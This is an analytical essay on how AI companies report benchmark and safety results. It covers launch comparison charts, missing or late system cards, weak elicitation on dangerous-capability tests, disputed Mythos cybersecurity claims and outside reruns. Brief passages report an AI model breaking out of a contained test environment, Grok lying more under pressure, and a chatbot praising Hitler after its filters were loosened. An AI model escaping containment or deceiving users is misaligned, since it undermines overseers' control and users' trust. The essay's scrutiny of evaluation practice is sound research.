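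Companies deal with differences in test conditions in different ways. For most tests, Meta ran each rival at its highest reasoning setting, then reported the higher of its own result and the one published by the rival's maker. This slightly favours the rival. If the two scores are equally noisy measurements of the same ability, picking the higher one adds about half a standard error. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* used rivals' published scores by default, and Google ran a rival itself only where it found no published or leaderboard score.

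When a chart uses copied scores, each company has chosen its own harness, in line with the defence. Each has also chosen its own server, time limit and number of attempts, so the chart compares the companies' best testing setups as well as their models. That may be useful to a buyer, because someone who pays for Claude will probably use it in Claude Code. It is less useful to someone who wants to put the model into their own software.

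The defence is weakest when developers have to produce a rival's scores themselves. For coding and agent tests, Meta ran a rival only if the rival's maker had not published a result. The harness matters most in these tests, and in those cases the maker has had no chance to show how it would have set up its model. A low score could mean that the rival's model is weak or that Meta's harness did not suit it.

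Meta's launch of Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026 shows that a company can apply such rules without setting up the comparison so that its own model wins. Meta compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, all at maximum reasoning effort, according to IntuitionLabs. Opus 5 led on four of the chart's rows, including the office-work tests GDPval-AA and AutomationBench, and Sol led on Meta's internal test of following instructions, as Tenten reports. Meta did not include Fable 5.1, but it had little time to do so, because Vals AI had published its first results for that model only a day before Artificial Analysis reported on Muse Spark 1.3.

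At first, however, only Meta's partners could use the maximum setting. Artificial Analysis scored it at 62 on its general index and the version then open to everyone at 61. Customers who assumed the two were the same would have been wrong by one point, a small error compared with the fall from o3's announced scores.

The same week, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* made the bolder claim that the model was state of the art in software engineering, among other fields. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with 113 tasks, OpenAI reported 74.1% for Astra, while Meta had just reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of about four points, so neither company had shown that its model was better. Google's November table gives OpenAI's claim more support, since Astra has the highest score in it on FrontierSWE 2.

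Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 88.8%. Some readers suspected that Meta had raised the server limits while still using the benchmark's standard name. Osmani, who passed on their concern, stressed that nobody had audited it. For the first Muse Spark, Meta had disclosed that every Terminal-Bench task ran with six processor cores and 8 GB of memory. If Meta again copied its rival's score from OpenAI, the two models ran on different servers. Anthropic found that generous settings can add six points, so either model could actually be ahead.

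## Safety results missing, late or not tied to the released model

Companies compete over the scores in comparison charts, so they almost always publish some at launch, but they report safety results less consistently. Suppose a company publishes no score for its new model on a widely used test of bias. It may never have tested for bias, or it may have run the test and withheld the result. It may also have published a result from its own private questions, which nobody can compare with a rival's result. All three cases leave the same blank cell in a table of shared benchmarks, although hiding a bad result is much worse than using an unusual test.

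### Blank cells in the AI Index

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares what developers reported for seven well-known models on nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsibility benchmarks. The safety and responsibility benchmarks cover subjects such as bias, factual accuracy, manipulation and resistance to harmful requests.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Safety benchmarks reported (of 9) |
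|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers filled 36 of the 63 capability cells (57%) but only 5 of the 63 safety cells (8%). According to Stanford HAI, only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the safety benchmarks. Stanford HAI also warns that the blanks do not mean companies ignore safety, because companies run internal tests and pay people to try to make their models misbehave. They rarely publish safety results on a common set of benchmarks.

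At least three of the blanks in the table are wrong if system cards count. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives scores for WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay, all on the safety list, so Grok 4.1 ties with Opus 4.5. Correcting the table raises the total to 8 of 63, or 13%, still far below the capability figure. The total also depends on which tests are listed. xAI reported results on a dozen tests created by other organisations, but nine are not counted because Stanford HAI did not include them.

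Other entries left blank also have published results. In *Silent Updates*, a study of nine model providers' safety documents, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note that Meta's card for Llama 4 covers cyber risks, weapons and child safety, with Llama 3.3 for comparison. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives changes in refusals since Gemini 3 Pro. These comparisons help readers judge whether a company's new model is safer than its last one, but not whether it is safer than a rival's.

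Sometimes readers cannot compare even a single company's models with each other. xAI measures refusals with an unpublished set of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. While testing Grok 4.1, it discovered that its earlier model cards had covered only the English requests, and warned that the new results were not directly comparable with the old ones.

xAI also published results that had become worse. On MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model lies under pressure, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 lied 49% of the time, up from 43% for Grok 4. That rise is probably too large to be chance. The rate at which it gave in to a user's wrong suggestion rose from 7% to 19%. In the text, xAI stresses that honesty training reduced lying. This may be true in comparison with the same model before that training, but only readers who check the table will learn that Grok 4.1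 lied more than its predecessor.

Reporting a result for every safety category would help less than it seems, because safety benchmarks with similar names often measure different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks that supposedly tested the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result in a commercial launch, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A company could therefore report a bias score that mostly reflects how well its model reasons. When tests agree only weakly, a company can also more easily choose one that favors its model.

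### Less detail about social impacts

The AI Index table shows seven models at one moment, while *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers several years of reporting. It draws on 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. The researchers scored each on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data or moderate content.

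A report scored 0 on a topic for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. The score measures how much a developer disclosed, not how good the test was.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports 2.64. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in openness, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic. A study that ignored the topic would not have entered the sample, whereas a developer got a zero for every topic it skipped. But the 0.77 seems to include reports that developers published after launch, and the quarterly figures imply an average of only 0.56 for launch reports.

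Weighting those quarterly figures by the number of models gives the following yearly averages.

| Year | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The overall average rose in the last quarter, from 0.28 in spring 2025 to 0.66 in the summer, against the earlier trend, although only 11 models came out that summer. A changing mix of developers could explain some of the earlier decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found it within individual companies. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one. The survey leaves out tests for risks such as biological weapons, so a company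 that shifted its effort from bias to those risks would appear to have become less open.

The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One called the environment a touchy subject and said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that their company played down bias because of the political climate. Others blamed a lack of staff or of good tests, and one said that evaluations were often run only if they helped sell the product, affected business metrics or were legally required.

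Ten anonymous interviews cannot show how common each motive is, but they suggest that different kinds of results are missing for different reasons. Developers used to publish environmental figures, so they know how to produce them, and the decline in reporting looks like a choice to withhold them. A lack of reliable tests is a more plausible explanation for missing privacy results.

### The fall in the Transparency Index

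Developers also scored lower on a broader measure of openness, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which checks whether companies disclose 100 kinds of information, from training data to the effects of their models after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37.

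The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed many of the indicators and scored a different set of companies. xAI and Midjourney were new to the index and scored 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 45.5. The researchers also gathered information differently. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), all 14 developers supplied their own reports, and many included information they had never published before. In 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies.

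It is fairer to compare only the companies that appeared in both years. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral may have fallen partly because it supplied no report in 2025, but Meta did supply one. The new indicators could account for the smaller losses, but they are less likely to explain Meta's 29-point fall when Amazon lost only 2.

Less than half of the index is about testing. In that part, Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations of capabilities and risks, but usually too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

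### Late and missing system cards

A late system card does the most harm in the weeks after launch, when customers are deciding whether to adopt the model. The table lists the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Launch | Safety document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | late March 2025 | six-page card three weeks later | early version, with a fuller report to follow |
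| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | none | "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | card dated 20 August | none |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | only a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking | none for this model |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | card without the promised risk tiers | published results under another framework |

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro with capability results, claiming that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins" (Fortune, 2025). It had not yet published a model card for 2.5 Pro, nor for Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). Google called 2.5 Pro experimental and later a preview, but the public could already use it, and Google was offering it widely to American students.

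When the card came out, it contained few details of safety tests (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that Google had either not finished testing or decided to hold back the results until the full release. Outsiders could not tell which. Google denied breaking its public commitments to report on safety and said it would publish a more complete safety report once per model family. Bankston worried that Google would then publish no separate results for versions tuned for a special purpose, such as cybersecurity.

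OpenAI's reason for giving GPT-4.1 no system card is reasonable for catastrophic risks but doesn't cover many other safety problems. Its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released the same week with a full safety report, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. If those more capable models were safe enough to release, GPT-4.1 was unlikely to create a new catastrophic risk. But how easily an attacker can get a model to ignore its instructions, for example, has little to do with the model's overall capability.

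CyberScoop reports that the security company SplxAI needed four to five hours to write effective protective instructions for GPT-4.1 when testing it. Jurinčić, whose team did this work, expected many businesses to switch from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's marketing kept comparing them. Companies without security specialists were likely to reuse their old instructions. These customers needed safety results for GPT-4.1 whether or not it was a frontier model. OpenAI has since published a system card for at least one model outside its top reasoning line. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes tests of harmful content, mental-health conversations and resistance to attacks.

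Grok 4 is the clearest case of a company testing a model for safety without publishing the results. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. xAI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and the results of its risk assessments. It did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a model card existed. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) was last updated about six weeks after the launch, so an earlier version may have appeared sooner.

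#### Stronger settings without their own safety results

The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro is about what counts as a separate model. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a LessWrong post by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, pointed out that OpenAI had published capability scores for Pro, including 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, but no safety results. The two had noticed the same problem with the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro after they accidentally ran a biology benchmark on it instead of the cheaper Thinking version, and found that Pro did considerably better.

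Commenters replied that Pro is probably the Thinking model with software that runs several attempts and picks the best. They argued that a safety test of the Thinking model therefore also covers Pro, since a determined user could build similar software. The post's authors accepted much of this and added a correction noting that Pro versions had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro.

They still have a good argument, because extra attempts can raise a score on a dangerous task just as they do on a mathematics test. OpenAI acknowledged this for GPT-5 when it tested the Pro version on biology because the ordinary version was already close to a risk threshold. If a company advertises a model's score with many attempts, readers need at least some safety results under the same conditions. xAI was more open about a similar gap. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says the company ran its tests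 with a single agent unless stated otherwise, although customers can also use a version in which several agents work together.

#### Promised assessments that did not appear

In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework required by a new California law. It promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control, which means an AI system escaping human direction. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

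OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had published assessments of both models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says that framework does not cover loss of control. This omission matters because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained test environment. OpenAI may have assessed the risk without publishing a tier, or it may not have assessed it.

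A system card can also become less informative even if it is long and published on time. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that Anthropic stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. It also criticises a background safeguard that weakens the model on certain advanced tasks without an explicit notice to users. Both choices appear specific to Anthropic, according to the analysis, but it finds that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 show safety regressions comparable to those in Anthropic's models.

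### Which version the safety results describe

The record is better on whether companies publish safety numbers at all. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine providers they studied do so, the exceptions being DeepSeek and Mistral. Six compare the results with those of earlier versions. The blanks in the AI Index are therefore not a sign that most large developers fail to test.

None of the nine, however, gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one the company tested. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for product lines. Developers can connect their software to a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not list the version tested for each result.

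A model can change considerably under the same name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. A company can also change a model's standing instructions, its filters or the rules that decide which model answers a request, all without retraining.

Suppose a company called Larkspur launches a model, Finch, in April, and its system card reports that Finch refuses 98% of harmful requests. Customers complain about needless refusals, so Larkspur loosens a filter in June, and the refusal rate falls to 90%. The model's name and system card stay the same. The 98% figure was accurate at launch, but anyone who relies on it in July will expect Finch to answer 2% of harmful requests when it now answers 10%.

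According to Stanford HAI, xAI's Grok chatbot began praising Adolf Hitler in July 2025, soon after an update that relaxed its safety filters. Grok 4 launched shortly afterward. A test run before the update would not have shown this behavior.

The zero out of nine partly reflects Abraham and Bucknall's demanding standard. They required public proof that the tested and deployed systems match, which a company that keeps its model secret cannot easily provide. One researcher did all the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence. Their finding about names is more damning, because a company could easily print a dated version number in its card. Only Anthropic came close, stating that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but for some dangerous-capability tests it reported the highest score from several internal versions.

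Testers can sometimes get stronger proof that a deployed model is the one they tested. Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later check that nothing in it has changed.

Some developers have begun to tie their results to particular model versions. xAI says in its Grok 4.6 card that the results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card for an update of 29 October 2026, and another to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra. Customers still have to trust that the company made no unannounced changes. Six of the nine providers also have terms of service that could discourage outsiders from running their own tests.

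## Dangerous-capability tests, where a low score is the favourable result

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A high score can delay the launch or oblige the company to add costly safeguards, whereas a high score on a coding test helps to sell the product. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a written policy that ties safeguards to the results of these tests, and a low score lets them release the model as planned.

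Dangerous-capability tests reverse the usual incentive for elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, because a low score is the favourable result. Many ordinary faults can lower a score, such as a harness that stops the model too early, a missing tool, or a grader that rejects a correct answer because of its format. When engineers see a disappointing score on a coding benchmark, they look for the fault. On a dangerous-capability test, the same fault produces a score that looks favourable, so it can go uncorrected without anyone intending it.

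In the Larkspur example, the company gives its model Finch a well-tuned harness, a full set of tools and ten attempts at each problem for the coding chart. It then tests Finch on 40 hacking challenges, with no tools and one attempt at each. Its policy requires extra safeguards if Finch solves 20 of them. Finch has a 5% chance on each challenge, solves about two, and goes on sale without the extra safeguards. With the tools, its chance per attempt would be 20%, and it would solve about eight. With the tools and ten attempts, its chance of solving a challenge at least once would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and it would solve about 36. Larkspur's published score is true, but it understates the risk because a criminal who buys access to Finch will use tools and keep trying.

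### Strong results, reassuring conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website on AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in June 2025. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he argued that the companies did not explain why their results implied safety and probably underestimated their models' capabilities.

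The biology results show the missing explanation most clearly. OpenAI ran four tests on o3. It described one as nearly saturated, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats. It did not say how it reached that conclusion or what score would have changed it. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison.

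Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds and repeatedly pointed out that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic thought might be dangerous. But a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. When Anthropic tested the earlier Sonnet 3.7, it said that one set of biology questions was saturated and could no longer rule out a dangerous level of skill. In its Claude 4 report, Anthropic used the same questions and said the models were below the threshold, but left out the warning.

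OpenAI's Deep Research agent solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI judged this score too low to indicate the danger it was testing for, but did not say what score would be high enough. Stein-Perlman criticised Google DeepMind less on cyberattacks, because its scores were low enough to suggest safety.

The companies offered these scores as evidence of safety, but a score above the experts' is poor evidence of safety without further argument. Their conclusion may still be right, since answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than making a weapon, and they may have had good reasons they did not publish.

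### How far weak elicitation can lower a score

Stein-Perlman's evidence of weak elicitation consists of cases where someone tested a model twice.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench subset (AI research), Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21, by Anthropic | 0.51, by METR |
| Meta's cyber test | 5%, by Meta | 100%, by other researchers |
| Google DeepMind's AI research test | about 0.15, one attempt | about 0.72, several attempts |

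Anthropic's newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic's score for the earlier model differed from the evaluation group METR's score for it by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models differed from each other. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that Meta's model was not dangerous, but a test set-up that gives 5% to a model capable of 100% would also have cleared a dangerous one. Google DeepMind recalculated its own score upwards, which a company trying to hide the result would be unlikely to do.

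The number of attempts a model gets is as much a policy choice as a technical one. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. Such a model would have a 65% chance of passing the task under that rule and a 10% chance with a single attempt. By 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their models one attempt at AI research tasks.

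Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked and says outsiders lack the information for a systematic analysis. The examples show that the error can be enormous, but not how often it is that large.

### A reporting standard, and three reports scored against it

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's results, a human or other comparison, and the interpretation. A report earns 1, 0.5 or 0 on each criterion. The criteria cover only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a bad test can score well if it gives readers enough information to see the test's flaws.

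One criterion covers which scores would rule a danger in or out. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert skill, because real laboratory work is harder than the test. A model that scores higher may have that skill and needs further testing. This reasoning depends on good elicitation, since a capable model in a poor harness will also score below 60%.

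Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard, which all three had helped to write, to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, apparently by merging alternatives such as human and automatic grading. At least one report met 16 of these in part or in full, but the reporting on any single test met fewer. No test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of its 19 applicable criteria, even partly. The best in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and OpenAI's coverage of o3 ranged from 11 of 20 on one test to 8 of 22 on another.

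None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Most importantly, they lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used 33 private questions on biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether these required simple facts or difficult planning.

Reed and colleagues also show how omitting expert scores can change what a result seems to mean. They added these scores to Google's chart and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of those comparisons is skewed in the model's favour, because the virologists took a harder version of the test.

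The same virology test appears in OpenAI's report, where o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a format in which the model must find every correct answer, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format therefore hid a real improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI probably didn't choose that format to hide the improvement, since SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, and the easier format made both models look more capable.

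Reed and colleagues propose that companies publicly register in advance what set of results would signal a substantially higher risk than they expect. A company could still revise its view later if it explained why. Registering would take little effort, and it would address the worst weakness in the 2025 reports, which is that a company can always conclude its results are not alarming if it has never said what would alarm it.

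The study covers one type of test and only three reports. These were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably worse. The scoring also takes judgement, though two researchers scored most tests independently, all three researchers discussed the results, and the companies had a chance to object.

### What later system cards have fixed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) answers several of these complaints. For each of four tests of laboratory skill, it gives a threshold based on the performance of human experts, a plain score, and a second score that counts refusals as successes. It includes the second score because Astra refuses some questions and a refusal can hide knowledge.

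| Test | Threshold | Plain score | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published protocols, open-ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The adjustment changes the result on the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions. Astra passes two thresholds without the adjustment and three with it. OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as having "High" biological capability as a precaution. OpenAI also now runs the virology test in SecureBio's harder format.

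The thresholds for OpenAI's next level of danger, "Critical", are less firmly established. They concern the design of new biological threats, and OpenAI says they are difficult to set. Astra scored below all four, but OpenAI introduced three of the tests in the same document as Astra's scores, so no outsider could have known those thresholds beforehand. OpenAI also ran these tests on a "helpful-only" version of Astra, trained without the usual refusals.

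An older test in the same card shows why a low score needs an explanation. Astra scored 0% at identifying which of five proteins would bind to a target, while its weaker predecessor had scored 7.6%. The helpful-only version also scored 0%, so refusals are not the cause. OpenAI retired the test and described its faults rather than treating the low score as reassuring. One fault was a variable name that had revealed to some earlier versions of the model that each question had a single right answer.

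Anthropic's reporting has improved in similar ways. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a "benchmark of notable capability" for each biology test, which comes close to stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion. In one test, experts tried to plan an attack with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. A median of 2 would suggest that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons, and a 4 from at least a third of the experts would suggest that it could help skilled teams make new ones. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4.

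For the automated biology tests, Anthropic refined its prompts by studying the model's failures, and reported the highest score from several saved versions and a helpful-only version. Reporting the highest score is the cautious choice here because a high score on a dangerous-capability test is unfavourable. With Llama 4, publishing the best of many versions made the model look better than the one people could download.

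Yet Anthropic's overall conclusion has become harder to check. Mythos Preview exceeded the thresholds on all of the company's automated AI research tests, so those tests could no longer show that the model fell short. Anthropic says its judgement of risk relies increasingly on subjective evidence, such as staff impressions. It also admits that, late in testing, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

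Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives much more evidence than the six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers open-ended questions, experts' attempts to extract dangerous help, and early results from an outside trial in which novices did real laboratory work with an older Gemini. But the company had also changed its framework between the two models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached a warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it scored better on some biology tests, because thresholds in the new framework depend on expected real-world harm as well as capability.

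Google DeepMind considers the new threshold better calibrated, and it may be right, since greater knowledge of biology does not necessarily make a model useful to a terrorist. The company also kept its safeguards in place. Still, a reader who sees only that Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the threshold could easily conclude that the danger had decreased. On cyberattacks, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and did set off the warning. It completed none of 13 newer challenges from start to finish, and the company judged that it had not reached the dangerous level.

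### Reasons to withhold details, or to assume the worst

Companies have a reason to withhold details of these tests that they don't have for coding tests, because a sample question about enhancing a virus, published with a good answer, could teach somebody how to do it. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let a company withhold hazardous details without losing marks if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms this in the report. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* accepts that this concern may explain some of the secrecy but doubts that it explains all of it. The concern cannot explain why a company leaves out the number of questions or the experts' average score.

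Some developers also need a low score less than they did, because they tighten safeguards when they cannot rule out a danger. Google DeepMind has such a rule. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could help people who have basic training make known weapons, and applied its stronger protections anyway.

Astra is the example that most disrupted its developer's work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

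An alarming score can also be good publicity. *Path to Astra* appeared two days before the launch and reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor and also used two previously unknown flaws. The results came from a version with special access for security work, which ordinary customers would not get. The announcement warned the public about the model's abilities and also advertised them to security companies.

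A company probably has the strongest incentive to get a low score when its model is just below a threshold and the safeguards for the next level are not ready. Once it has built those safeguards or decided to limit access, a high score is much less of a problem, and it may have reason to try as hard to bring out the model's full capability as it would for a coding benchmark.

### Did Anthropic overstate what Mythos could do?

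Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model a watershed for computer security and reported that it had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. In a test on the Firefox browser, it developed working attacks 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so twice.

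The Firefox figure soon circulated as a 72% success rate, which critics called misleading. Anthropic's own system card supports much of their objection. The test used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally stops an attack from reaching the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues also disclose this, but in a footnote. Anthropic supplied the model with crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, sorted into 50 categories, and ran five trials per category, 250 in all. Almost every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%, by one critic's reading.

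The 181 successes should therefore not be counted as separate feats, and 72% is not the chance that Mythos could break into someone's browser. The comparison between models is more reliable, because Opus 4.6 had the same flaws available and the sandbox was missing for it too. Across both versions of the test, Mythos used four distinct flaws, while Opus could use only one, unreliably. Picking the two best flaws out of 50 categories is also a skill that matters, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

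Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticised the claim about thousands of flaws for relying on only 198 manual reviews. In those reviews, outside experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. How the flaws were chosen for review is a bigger weakness than the number of reviews, since a random sample of 198 would have a standard error of only about 2 points. Anthropic says it sends the most severe flaws to human reviewers first, so the sample was probably not random, and the 89% may not hold for the rest. The article adds that many of the flaws are in older software or are impossible to exploit, which would matter more than a few wrong severity ratings.

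Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. This weakens the claim that Mythos was a sudden leap, but how much depends on how much help Aisle gave its models. It is easier to recognise a flaw after someone has announced it than to find it in a large program.

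Outsiders could not check most of the claims at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. For some findings, Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Anthropic promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the file in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that until a file is released, outsiders cannot use its hash to check what it contains.

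The best early support for the claim that Mythos is good at finding security flaws came from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (May 2026) says that Mozilla fixed an unprecedented number of hidden flaws with the help of Mythos and other AI models. Only a few months earlier, according to Mozilla, open-source projects had mostly known AI-written bug reports as unwanted "slop". Mozilla had worked with Anthropic and does not give Mythos all the credit, but it had to repair the flaws itself and had little to gain from inventing them. Its account does not show how often Mythos could turn the flaws into attacks on a fully protected browser.

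## What repeat tests by outsiders have found

Outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview when the company made them, but they can rerun public benchmarks on commercially available models. In the best-known comparison, the reruns produced almost the same scores as those in the launch materials. If developers routinely inflated their scores, the rerun scores should have been clearly lower.

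### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with scores from its own tests. For each company, it used only the best-performing model it had tested.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
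| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI counted a gap as significant if it exceeded about 1.96 standard errors in either direction. GPT-5's gap was 0.55 standard errors, and no model's gap exceeded 1. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare, and it found no sign that developers had used majority votes to raise these scores.

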